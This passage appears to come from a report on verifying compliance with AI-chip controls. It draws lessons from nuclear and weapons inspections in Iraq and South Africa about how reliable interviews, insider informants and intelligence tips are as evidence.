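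Baker and colleagues note that interviews may reveal violations through such inconsistencies, though this depends on whether accomplices can lie undetected. They mention better lie-detection technology as a possibility but warn that its users could abuse it. Interviews are more reliable when staff want to help, as they did at South Africa's pilot plant. In Iraq in 2002 and 2003, many scientists would talk to inspectors only with a witness or a tape recorder present, which made their denials less convincing even though they were largely true.

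Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in 1995 and told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons. But insiders can also be wrong or dishonest. Another Iraqi, code-named Curveball, told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The US government used his story to argue for the war, and he later admitted making it up. A competitor or a dismissed employee might have reasons to send a chip verifier a false report, so the verifier should treat an insider's report as a reason to check particular chips, dates and buildings.

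Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared sites, where other evidence is weakest, by intercepting messages, recruiting sources, tracking purchases and breaking into computers. Baker and colleagues point out that such evidence is harder for third parties to verify, and governments are often reluctant to reveal how they obtained it. This is less of an obstacle under an export licence than under a treaty, because the government issuing the licence could use secret information to choose which sites to inspect without publishing it.

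South Africa's test site shows how much such a tip can achieve. Stumpf writes that the superpowers noticed the test preparations in the Kalahari in 1977, supposedly by satellite, and pressured South Africa into abandoning the site. The bomb programme continued for another 12 years. In 1992 the IAEA's team, acting on information it had received, asked to visit the same site, and the building it visited was probably the right one.
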